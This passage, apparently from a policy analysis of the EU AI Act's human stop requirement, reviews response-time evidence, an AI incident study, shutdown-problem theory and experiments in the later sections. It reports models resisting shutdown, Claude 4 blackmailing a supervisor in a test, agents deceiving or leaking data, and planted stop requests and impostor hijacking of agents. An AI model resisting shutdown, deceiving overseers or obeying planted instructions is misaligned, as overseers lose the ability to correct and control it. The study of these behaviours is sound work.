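| Automatic stop | 0.5 s | none | none | 2 s | 2.5 s | 5 | 35 m |

The times are invented, but the proportions are plausible for someone who has other work to do. A provider that only makes the halt faster can save at most 2 of the 37 seconds, because the person takes up the other 35.

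Unlike a car, software that issues decisions can hold its outputs before they take effect. If the provider holds each one for a minute, all 74 decisions are still waiting when the system halts, and the overseer can cancel them. The hold has to last longer than the slowest plausible stop. A minute's delay is harmless for a benefits letter but not for an emergency call.

### How quickly drivers take over

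Researchers have studied human response times most closely in automated cars that signal the driver to take control. In 2019 Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 such studies and found that drivers took control in a little under three seconds on average. Drivers responded faster when the signal included sound or vibration as well as a visual alert, and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

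An average response time doesn't show how slow some responses are. In 2017 the human-factors researchers Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles an hour to take over the driving when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and typically longer if they were busy with another task. Most, but not all, would have taken over within the ten seconds that the UN rule on lane-keeping normally allows, so the car still has to be able to stop itself.

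These experiments also start timing when the car makes its request, so they leave out the time a driver needs to notice a fault the car has missed. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber had not designed the car to alert the safety driver, who was looking away and braked only after the collision. With an alert at first detection and an average response time, the driver would have had about three seconds to brake. But the software had not yet recognised the pedestrian as a danger, and drivers would soon ignore an alarm that sounded for every uncertain object.

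The recruiter who oversees the CV sorter is in a position more like the safety driver's than that of the people in the simulators, because nobody tells her when she will need to step in. Perez points out that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them. He also cites exercises in which AI models tried to undermine human checks and succeeded partly because the people checking had become inattentive and trusting.

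### Why pilots rarely break off a landing

Airline pilots rarely stop a landing when airline policy requires it, despite their training and instruments. The policy applies when an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or descending too steeply below a set height. The pilots must then make a go-around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing and trying again. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable and only about 3% of those end in a go-around.

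The 3% figure comes from earlier industry work. Blajev and Curtis (2017) tried to explain it in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*. They surveyed 2,340 pilots, who described in detail either the last unstable approach they had continued or the last go-around they had flown. Pilots who had done both described one chosen at random, so differences between the two sets of accounts are less likely to come only from differences between the pilots.

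The pilots had little awareness of the risks and did not think the criteria for going around were realistic. Their managers paid little attention to the problem. Only 164 of the 880 visitors to a separate survey for managers completed it (19%), compared with 34% for the pilots' much longer survey. Blajev and Curtis treat this as a first sign of disengagement, but it also means the managers who replied may be untypical.

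The 3% figure measures only how often crews obey the rule, and most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing. Blajev and Curtis concede that the Foundation's criteria may encourage go-arounds when the risk is very low. Going around also has dangers, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome in about one in ten go-arounds.

Even so, obeying the rule more often would probably prevent many accidents. According to a Foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, a go-around would have prevented 83% of them. Crews started a go-around in only 17% of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. That sample leaves out every go-around that prevented an accident, so pilots in real danger probably go around more than 17% of the time.

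An overseer of an AI system could easily learn the same habit. If four out of five of a monitor's alarms are false, as with the emergency-call system, she will get used to carrying on despite them, and she will usually be right.

### Two accidents on one escalator

Pressing an escalator's stop button requires no training. At about five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The steps caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat.

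More than a dozen people passed McCluskey over the next 22 minutes, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), a Spanish-language account of reporting by NBC Boston and the Boston Globe. Two of them briefly tried to help, but nobody pressed the stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

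Indifference does not explain all of this. The two people who tried to help pulled at him by hand and then moved on. Perhaps they did not know about the button or did not think of it. Others were using the staircase alongside and may not have understood what they saw. Perez also cites research on security-camera footage from several countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, so the riders at Davis were not typical.

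Boston's transit authority, the MBTA, then launched a campaign to remind riders about the stop buttons. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes the MBTA's statement that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency. In neighbouring Cambridge, the city's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises people to note where the buttons are as they approach an escalator.

On 31 July 2026 the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider ahead of her pressed the stop button and that the woman escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the time before the escalator stopped at about two minutes. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that the MBTA praised the rider.

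Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign worked. News of the death may have had more effect than the campaign, and in July somebody happened to be standing just ahead of the woman. Two minutes is also a long time for software, since a system making 120 decisions a minute would make 240.

Unlike a passing rider, an overseer under Article 14 is assigned to watch the system. But if an employer gives ten recruiters access to the stop control and puts none of them in charge, each may assume a colleague will deal with the problem. It is better to put one named person in charge on each shift and still let the others use the control.

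### What happened in 1,213 AI incidents

Perez's study of 1,213 incidents gives the broadest picture of what happens when AI systems do harm. He started with 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, as it stood in May 2026, and removed 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm. He had already set aside another 80 to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, worked independently.

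| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No stop: none available, though one was possible | 632 | 52% |
| No stop: one was available but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| Stopped by a private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 | 6% |
| Stopped by an agency or government order | 58 | 5% |
| Stopped by a court | 41 | 3% |
| Stopped by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 3% |
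| Stopped by a technical cutoff built into the system | 32 | 3% |

241 incidents had a stop and 972 did not. Built-in cutoffs, the closest thing in the table to the AI Act's stop function, were the rarest kind of stop. Perez did not class any incident as impossible to stop even in principle.

In 340 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't, as with the escalator and the unstable approach. In another 241, the system stopped. That is about 41% of the 581 incidents in which somebody could have stopped it. The real rate is probably higher, because the database misses many stops that prevented harm.

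In 506 of the 632 incidents where a stop was possible but absent, a means of stopping the system existed, but people lacked the legal or institutional authority to use it. In the other 126, the technology was missing. These proportions change sharply with the type of harm and the system's autonomy.

| Incidents with no stop available | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
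|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System without autonomy | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| System that acts by itself over several steps | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Of the 51 physical-harm cases that lacked the technology, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, 15 involved vehicles and 9 involved robots. Most of the chatbot cases concerned self-harm or bad medical advice. A stop button would be of little use to an overseer in those cases unless something alerted her to the one harmful conversation among thousands.

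More autonomous systems were stopped more often. The share stopped was 18% for systems without autonomy, 23% for those that assist a decision and 32% for those that act by themselves. The pattern held after Perez accounted for the type of harm. Companies and regulators may watch robotaxis more closely than scoring software, or robotaxis may be riskier. Perez cannot tell these explanations apart with his data.

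#### How far to trust the figures

The database contains only reported incidents, and half of them date from 2024 or later. For 80% of incidents, the two models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system, but they gave the same answer about whether a stop had been feasible for only 60%. The total of 972 is therefore more reliable than its split into 340 and 632.

Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had set beforehand, and personally decided those that involved autonomous systems or physical harm. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. No one else checked his judgements. One of his rules inflates the 506 by counting deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although he accepts that no technology can reliably screen them out in advance.

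Perez's distinction between stops and non-stops is also hard to follow in places. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over, yet he does count Uber's suspension of its tests after the death in Tempe.

The study also doesn't measure how quickly people stopped the systems. One of the 41 court stops is a 2019 order on a debt raised by Australia's automated "robodebt" system. The court made that order after the government had already abandoned that method of raising debts. The share of incidents stopped in time must therefore be below the 20% that were stopped at all.

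### What makes a timely stop more likely

An overseer decides faster if she has a trigger she doesn't have to interpret. Blajev and Curtis think automated alerts for unstable approaches could be the single most effective remedy, partly because they leave less to the pilot's judgement. For the CV sorter, the rule might be to stop whenever the rejection rate for applicants with a career gap is more than twice the rate for everyone else. The fault described earlier, with rates of 95% and 40%, would have triggered this rule. Overseers also have to trust the trigger, and the pilots didn't trust theirs. An employer should therefore revise a rule that mostly produces false alarms.

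Triggers are harder to write for an agent that drifts away from its task through a series of reasonable-looking steps. Perez cites a 2026 study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If the agent takes a step every ten seconds, the warning comes 37 seconds ahead on average. The overseer in the original example needs 19 seconds to notice an alert and stop the system, so she would usually be in time. At one step every three seconds, she would have only about 11 seconds, and the monitor would have to stop the agent itself.

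People also need to be able to stop a system without being blamed. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for an overseer who takes the blame for a system she does not control. If a manager questions every stop but never asks why someone failed to stop, staff learn that doing nothing is safer. Blajev and Curtis recommend the reverse for airlines, with a non-punitive follow-up each time a crew continues an unstable approach to landing, and with targets for compliance. An employer that copies this should count how often overseers stop the system when the trigger is met, because a target for the number of stops would encourage needless ones, which have their own drawbacks.

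Drills help people reach the control and use it. Drivers respond faster after an earlier takeover, which suggests that even one rehearsal helps, at least for a while. An overseer may go years without seeing a real fault, so the employer should let her press the actual control on a test copy of the system, sometimes without warning and sometimes during a night shift.

There is less evidence that these measures work than that the problem exists. Blajev and Curtis derived their recommendations from surveys and had not yet tested them. Drivers in simulators know that something is going to happen. Deployers will have to find out what works with their own staff. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) argue in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists without showing that oversight works.

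### When a person can be the main protection

A human stop can be the main protection if a slow but plausible overseer can complete all four stages within the process safety time, and if people can repair whatever the system does in the meantime. The CV sorter meets these conditions because it sends emails only once an hour, provided that the recruiter gets an alert about the fault. It fails at night if the emails still go out while she is asleep, but the employer can hold them until morning.

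When harm can occur within seconds, only an automatic stop can be the main protection. The provider cannot rely on a person to react in time when a pedestrian steps in front of a driverless car or a robot arm closes on a hand. The person overseeing the system still needs a stop control for slower faults.

Many systems need both human intervention and automatic safeguards. A patient who is awake and hears her insulin pump's alarm has time to act, but she may sleep through a fault for hours, so the pump also needs an automatic limit on the dose.

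An automatic stop has to lead to a state that is safe without anyone's judgement. The emergency-call system may have no such state on a busy night, so it makes sense to let a monitor raise the alarm and leave the decision to a dispatcher. If a system is too fast for a person to stop and too dangerous to stop automatically, the provider should slow it down or let it do less. At 10 decisions a minute instead of 120, about six decisions would get through during the 37-second stop.

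## Can an AI system resist being stopped, and does the Act deal with that?

Slowing a system down gives its overseer more time, unless the system uses that time to avoid the stop. A lathe, an insulin pump and the CV sorter cannot do that, but an agent might, because it plans several steps ahead, reads messages and acts through other programs. Perez found no incident that was impossible to stop, so the evidence that AI systems might resist comes mainly from theory and tests.

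### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

Suppose the employer's recruitment agent has the goal of filling twelve vacancies by Friday. If the recruiter halts it on Wednesday, some vacancies will stay open. If the agent compares plans by how many vacancies they fill, it will rank a plan in which it keeps running above the same plan with a halt on Wednesday. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent would rank the plans this way even if it had no fear of being switched off and nobody had told it to survive.

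The argument matters only for systems that can interfere with being stopped. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that has no information that people can shut it down and no way to prevent them. Whether it stops depends only on people, and the same is true of the CV sorter. Once an agent can both predict a stop and interfere with it, the outcome also depends on the agent's preferences. Here, as in Thornley's paper, "preferences" is shorthand for behaving as if it had them.

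The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds gaps in this argument. First, an agent can have several goals, and one may be to respect what people ask of it, which gives it a reason not to resist being stopped. Second, arguments about human extinction need agents to resist a stop even when their own actions are leading to catastrophe, which would defeat most goals. The second gap matters little for Article 14, because an overseer mostly deals with ordinary faults, and an agent that is emailing the wrong candidates may have no sign that anything is wrong. The first matters more, because the question becomes whether developers can reliably train a system to respect people's requests.

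*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to a mathematical result by Turner and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that the best strategies for most goals tend to avoid shutdown. The objection is that a result about most conceivable goals may reveal little about a particular agent's goals.

### What a stoppable agent would have to be like

Thorstad lists the four conditions under which Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong called an agent "corrigible" in 2015. The agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

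They could not find a utility function (a score for every possible outcome) that would make an agent behave like this. An agent that scores higher by working than by being shut down has a reason to keep people away from the button, while one that scores higher by being shut down has a reason to press it. Armstrong proposed adding a correction that always makes the two scores equal. But an agent indifferent to the button also has no reason to repair it, which breaks the third condition.

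Thornley's version of the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard.

The first covers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose it expects a 30% chance of a press if it does nothing and 10% if it tries to prevent one. If six conditions hold, most of which look harmless, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the press, because that makes its preferred result more likely. Two of the conditions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and that it does not mind the act of interfering.

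The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have a preference about being shut down. Suppose an agent that discovers facts can find between zero and five in a short run that ends in shutdown, or between zero and five in a long run. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are consistent and it can rank every pair, it can be indifferent in at most six, so in at least 30 it has a reason to cause or prevent the button press.

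The third theorem shows that a patient agent, such as one that would discover one fact fewer today in order to discover several more next week, will in some cases also give something up today to influence whether anyone presses the button next week. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. Developers cannot simply train patience away, because it is part of what makes an agent useful on long tasks.

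Thorstad compares the agent with his dog, which wants to eat something it has found but drops it when asked. An agent could similarly prefer to keep working until someone tells it to stop, and then prefer to stop. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike interfering with the stop button. He doubts that developers could become confident that this dislike was strong and general enough, because they cannot yet predict or explain much of what their systems do.

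### Learning from interruptions

A system that does not plan around its stop button may still learn to avoid being stopped. Suppose a warehouse robot learns by trial and error and can take a short route worth 10 points or a long one worth 8. The overseer stops it on half of its trips along the short route, and a stopped trip earns nothing. If the robot values each route by the average points it has received, it values the short route at 5 and switches to the long one. It has learned to avoid the place where people stop it, although nobody intended this.

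Orseau and Armstrong, who studied this problem in 2016, called a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it ends up learning the behaviour that would be best without them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which includes a test of this kind, explains that when an interruption overrides the robot's action, whether the system is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Some methods, such as Q-learning, update their estimates from the best action available at the next step, whatever the robot actually did, so the robot still values the short route at 10. Others, such as Sarsa, learn from the action that followed, interruptions included, and value the route at 5. A simple modification can sometimes make these methods safely interruptible too.

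Even Q-learning is safely interruptible only if the robot explores enough, according to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The result covers what a system learns from past interruptions, not an agent that has read about stop buttons and can work out in advance how one would affect its plan. The warehouse robot is still a warning for providers that retrain their products on records from customers. If the records score every halted task as a failure, the next version may learn to avoid whatever made overseers press stop, which could include showing them the problem.

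### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) takes a more hopeful approach. It models a robot that tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the recruitment agent is about to send a job offer. It estimates a 60% chance that the offer is worth +10 to the employer and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

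- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a recruiter who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the good offers and blocks the bad ones.

The agent does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off, since she knows something it doesn't. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, blocking a good offer or allowing a bad one, deferring to her is worth 0.6 × (1 − *p*) × 10 − 0.4 × *p* × 10 = 6 − 10*p*. Deferring is better than acting at once only if *p* is below 0.4.

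By the same calculation, deferring is better than acting at other levels of confidence too, as long as the overseer errs less often than the agent expects to err by going ahead.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Overseer's error rate must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
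| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | No error rate is low enough |

An agent that is certain, rightly or wrongly, expects to gain nothing by deferring, even to a perfect overseer. A faulty agent that is 99% sure a bad offer is good will resist a recruiter who is right 95 times out of 100. A very unsure agent is harmless but useless, because it asks about everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between these extremes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfect, a robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is somewhat uncertain.

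An overseer can also look less reliable than she is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person who must choose between options she cannot compare. A recruiter who cannot compare two candidates, for example, may pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday. An agent that treats this inconsistency as error will raise its estimate of *p* and may stop deferring to her without good reason.

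Two further weaknesses concern information. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues acknowledged that an agent with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, get the information and then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work by Garber and colleagues in which private information leads even agents that share the human's goals to resist shutdown. For example, the recruitment agent might have read a candidate's message that the recruiter has not seen, and conclude that the recruiter is about to make a mistake.

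The game's largest assumption is that the robot already aims at what the human wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that developers do not yet know how to guarantee this.

### Three proposals for what the agent should prefer

Thornley drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. His proposed agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. An agent that finds five facts in a short run and five in a long run equally good will prefer the long run once it offers six, whereas Thornley's agent will still have no preference and so has no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Thornley and colleagues have since trained small agents to behave roughly like this in simple grid worlds, a much simpler setting than that of a language model with an email account. Designers would also need to limit this lack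 of preference to shutdowns that people order, because a delivery robot should still avoid running out of battery.

Benavoli and his colleagues instead give the stop instruction absolute priority, because a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. If the recruitment agent earns 10 points for each vacancy it fills and loses 100 for ignoring a stop, it comes out 10 points ahead by ignoring the stop and filling eleven more vacancies. Raising the penalty to 1,000 only moves the break-even point to 100 vacancies. Under a lexical order, the agent first compares options by whether they obey the instruction and counts vacancies only to break ties, so no number of vacancies can outweigh a stop.

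An agent that simply liked being off would seek shutdown, so its priority must be to follow the instruction, stopping when told to stop and continuing when told to continue. They concede that this is hard to learn from the examples of human choices that developers use for training. An agent that gave obedience absolute priority might also refuse to work if working carried even a one-in-a-million chance of missing a stop command, so somebody has to decide which risks it may ignore.

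In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) would make being shut down the AI's main goal and its useful task secondary. The AI sits inside two nested enclosures, with a shutdown button just outside the inner one. The inner enclosure is deliberately weak, and the outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. An AI of ordinary ability cannot get out of the inner enclosure, so it does its task. An AI capable enough to be dangerous can get out, and it then switches itself off.

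This deliberately breaks Thornley's rule against causing shutdown, and Conitzer lists many ways it could fail. The AI might shut itself down destructively, or first create other systems to ensure that it was shut down. People might keep switching it back on behind stronger barriers until the safeguard was meaningless. They might also come to depend on the AI before it found the button. That last problem nearly rules the idea out for emergency calls, because callers would lose the system without warning. The idea is better suited to laboratory tests of a powerful new model than to emergency dispatch.

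### Do current models resist?

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

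Instructions made a large difference. When the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over all others. Benavoli and colleagues point out that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A provider would naturally put it in the system prompt.

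Thorstad doubts that this is strong evidence of catastrophic risk. The resistance arose in a single harmless task, and most of the stubborn cases came from one model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, also eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. It disappeared even when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. The models seem more likely to have been trying to finish the task.

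That is reassuring about the models' motives but less so for an overseer, because a recruiter who presses stop does not have time to find the wording that makes her model stop.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tested a wider range of behaviour. They used language models to write 1,396 workplace scenarios in which nobody asked for anything harmful but a harmful shortcut was available, and ran 21 agents through them. Another model judged the results. On average, the agents took a risky action, such as deceiving someone or leaking data, in 20.9% of cases. The rate was 15.8% when the pressure in the scenario came from a threatened shutdown or restriction, and 26.0% when it came from a chance to save effort.

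The 15.8% measures harmful actions under that kind of pressure, not refusals to stop. The scenarios were designed to tempt agents into misbehaving, so the rate does not predict how often an agent misbehaves in normal use. Blackmail occurred in only 0.3% of cases. That behaviour had become well known through a 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude 4, given fictional emails, threatened to expose a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown.

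The newest study comes closer to testing what happens when an overseer presses stop. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, took recordings of agents doing programming work, cut the recordings off at various points and inserted a request to stop. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first have a program check the request's digital signature. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for 63,000 tests in total.

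On average, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of the tests based on one standard set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a second set and 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. On the developers' recordings, Qwen 3.8 27B, a model that anyone can download, ignored 18.2% of plain requests to stop, while four of the seven models stopped every time. Qwen's failure rate was 0.9% on the first task set and 11.7% on the second, so a provider that tested it only on the first would have greatly underestimated how often it fails to stop.

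Some models carried on after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine, which happened in 61% of the failures on the developers' recordings. Others treated the request as a deadline. When told to stop because it had used 95% of its token budget (a limit on how much text it could process), Kimi K3 wrote that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

The researchers counted postponing as a failure. In nearly a fifth of the failures on the developers' recordings, the model had accepted the stop but chosen the wrong option. In the two sets of standard tasks, the models' commands never ran. An operator could have ended the program without asking the model. The figures therefore show how well a stop works when it depends on the model's cooperation, which is only one way to build a stop.

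### Stopping for the wrong person

A model that obeys every request to stop will also obey requests it should ignore. Biyani and colleagues tested for this by hiding a request to halt in files and search results that the agents read during their work. The models had no signature check in this test. The table compares the results with those for genuine requests on the second task set.

| Model | Ignored a genuine stop, signature check available | Ignored a genuine stop, no check | Obeyed a planted stop, no check |
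|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check the sender, the most obedient models were usually the easiest to fool. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests, but also nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. With the check, it obeyed every genuine request on these tasks. The check plausibly helps against impostors too, but the researchers did not repeat the planted requests with it in place. In 77% of the failures to stop without the check, the model carried on without saying so. An overseer therefore has to look at what the agent does next, because it may not tell her that it is refusing.

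The case Perez cites, in which an impostor took over an agent by copying its owner's display name, comes from Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026). When the impostor changed his name in a channel where he had already spoken with the agent, it compared his user number with the owner's and refused. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange, and it accepted him. Shapira and colleagues write in their summary that the agent complied with a shutdown, but in a caption only that it began preparing one. It is clearer that he had the agent delete its stored memory and settings.

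In another of their cases, a researcher made the same agent feel, or behave as if it felt, so guilty about a privacy breach that it agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered again each time somebody wrote, and it could not halt its own processing. Even an agent that is willing to stop therefore needs a stop function that works from outside.

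Stopping a high-risk system wrongly can be as serious as failing to stop it. If a message could halt a hospital's triage software, an attacker could stop it without breaking into anything. It is safer to remove the stop command from the conversation and put it in a control that only logged-in overseers can use. Article 15(5) of the Act supports this approach by requiring high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use or performance.

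### What the Act asks for

Article 14(4)(e) requires that the overseer be able to interrupt the system, not that the system be disposed to accept interruption. In one respect this makes the rule stricter than the research on shutdown, because the provider's good intentions and the model's training are no defence. If an agent can disable the stop control, the overseer lacks the ability the Act requires, whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour.

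Recital 73 comes closer to addressing resistance. Where appropriate, oversight measures should guarantee that the system is subject to built-in operating constraints that it cannot override itself, and that it is "responsive to the human operator". The constraints are a barrier, but "responsive" could mean either that the operator has a working control or that the system is disposed to comply. A provider whose agent can switch off its own stop control would find it hard to reconcile that design with the recital.

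The table sets the demands that Soares and Thornley make of an agent beside the Act.

| What the agent should do | Does the Act require it? |
|---|---|
| Shut down on command | Yes, as an ability of the overseer |
| Not prevent the command | In effect, through point (e) read with recital 73 |
| Not cause the command | Not mentioned |
| Not deceive the people in charge | Only indirectly: the overseer must be able to understand and monitor the system |
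| Repair a broken stop control | Not of the system; keeping the control working is a task for people |
| Keep any new agents it starts stoppable | Not mentioned, but it follows if they are part of the system that must halt |

Article 9, on risk management, fills some of the gaps. It requires providers to deal with foreseeable risks, and after the published experiments a provider can hardly claim it was unforeseeable that an agent built on a language model might fail to obey a stop. The Act also requires the companies that make the largest general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, and recital 110 includes problems of control and alignment with human intent among these. A provider that builds a recruitment agent on such a model may benefit from that work, but it still has to supply the stop function itself.

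Perez objects that rules like point (e) rarely specify how to handle resistance or evasion. Thornley called Article 14 a good provision when asked about it online, but after seeing the wording of point (e) he agreed that it could be more specific.

### Are controls outside the model enough?

Many engineers would say that the model's preferences don't matter if a separate program can cut it off, and there are good reasons for this view. Engineers can test a small conventional program, like the one in the Simplex design, far more thoroughly than a neural network. Revoking a password has the same effect whether the agent is cooperative, confused or hostile. No one has yet shown how to build a capable agent that stays willing to be corrected, and the ShutdownMod results show how much that willingness can vary with the setting and the wording.

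The opposing view is that a control outside the model works only if the person overseeing it knows that she should use it. If the recruitment agent also writes the daily report she reads, it can leave out the complaints, and she may never press the button, however reliable it is. Chen and colleagues found deception in 37% of the scenarios designed to tempt agents into it. Conitzer similarly argues that shutdown on command requires people to judge the system correctly and then act on that judgement, even if they are enjoying its benefits. An agent may also find routes that its designers did not know about, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did in July 2026.

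A more optimistic version of the second view is that ordinary training could make a model's willingness to be corrected stable, because it rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* attributes this idea to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The low failure rates of four of the seven models in ShutdownMod are compatible with it, but also with training that works well on familiar kinds of request and less well on others. Fable 5's 23% failure rate without a signature check fits the latter explanation better.

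Most of the problems raised by the second view can also be addressed outside the model. If the agent can reach the stop control, the provider should remove that access. If the agent writes its own reports, the overseer should get her figures from the mail server or the bank. These remedies are easy to apply to a system with a narrow task. They become burdensome when an agent is useful because it has wide access and works for days without supervision, which is also when its preferences matter most. Training has drawbacks too, since Thorstad argues that the technical solutions proposed so far would make models perform considerably worse, which he calls a safety tax.

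For most of the systems Annex III describes, such as CV sorters and credit scorers, controls outside the model are enough, because the software cannot interfere with them. For agents, providers should rely first on outside controls and second on the model's behaviour. If a model outputs a promise to stop, the provider should not count that as a "similar procedure" under point (e), even if the model has stopped in every test so far.

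The Commission could be more specific about resistance without settling any of the theory. Guidance on Article 14 could take the Machinery Regulation's rule that nothing may block a stop command, apply it to software, and add that the stop must work without relying on the model to comply.

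## How can a provider show that the stop function works?

A stop function that does not depend on the model is easier to test. It needs testing because it can be broken for months before anyone uses it, like the emergency stop on a lathe.

### What the provider must write down

The AI Act requires evidence in two documents, the technical documentation and the instructions for use. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 requires, the metrics the provider used to measure compliance, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Under Article 13(3)(d), the instructions for use must describe the oversight measures. Neither Annex IV nor Article 13(3)(d) mentions a stop button, so the provider has to decide what to write about it.

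The sorter's instructions are for the recruiter and should cover where the control is, how long the halt takes, what happens to unsent emails and how to restart. The technical documentation is for the authorities and should cover why the resulting state is safe and how the provider tested it. The deployer normally receives only the instructions, so an employer that wants to see the test reports before buying has to ask for them.

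Under the EU's Omnibus, small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form for the technical documentation, but this does not relax the requirements of Article 14.

Companies can use online tools to check compliance with the Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that only four of the tools it examined covered record-keeping, and only four covered accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also cites earlier work arguing that compliance depends on auditable processes and evidence, not one-off declarations.

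### Who checks the evidence

For most Annex III uses, including CV sorting, the provider checks its own system before putting it on the market, and nobody outside the company has to see the stop work. Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may currently need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Even then, the provider can choose to check its own system if it has followed officially recognised standards that cover all the requirements.

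The notified body that assesses a surgical robot as a medical device must also assess it against Article 14. The body can ask for further tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws in Section A of Annex I have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

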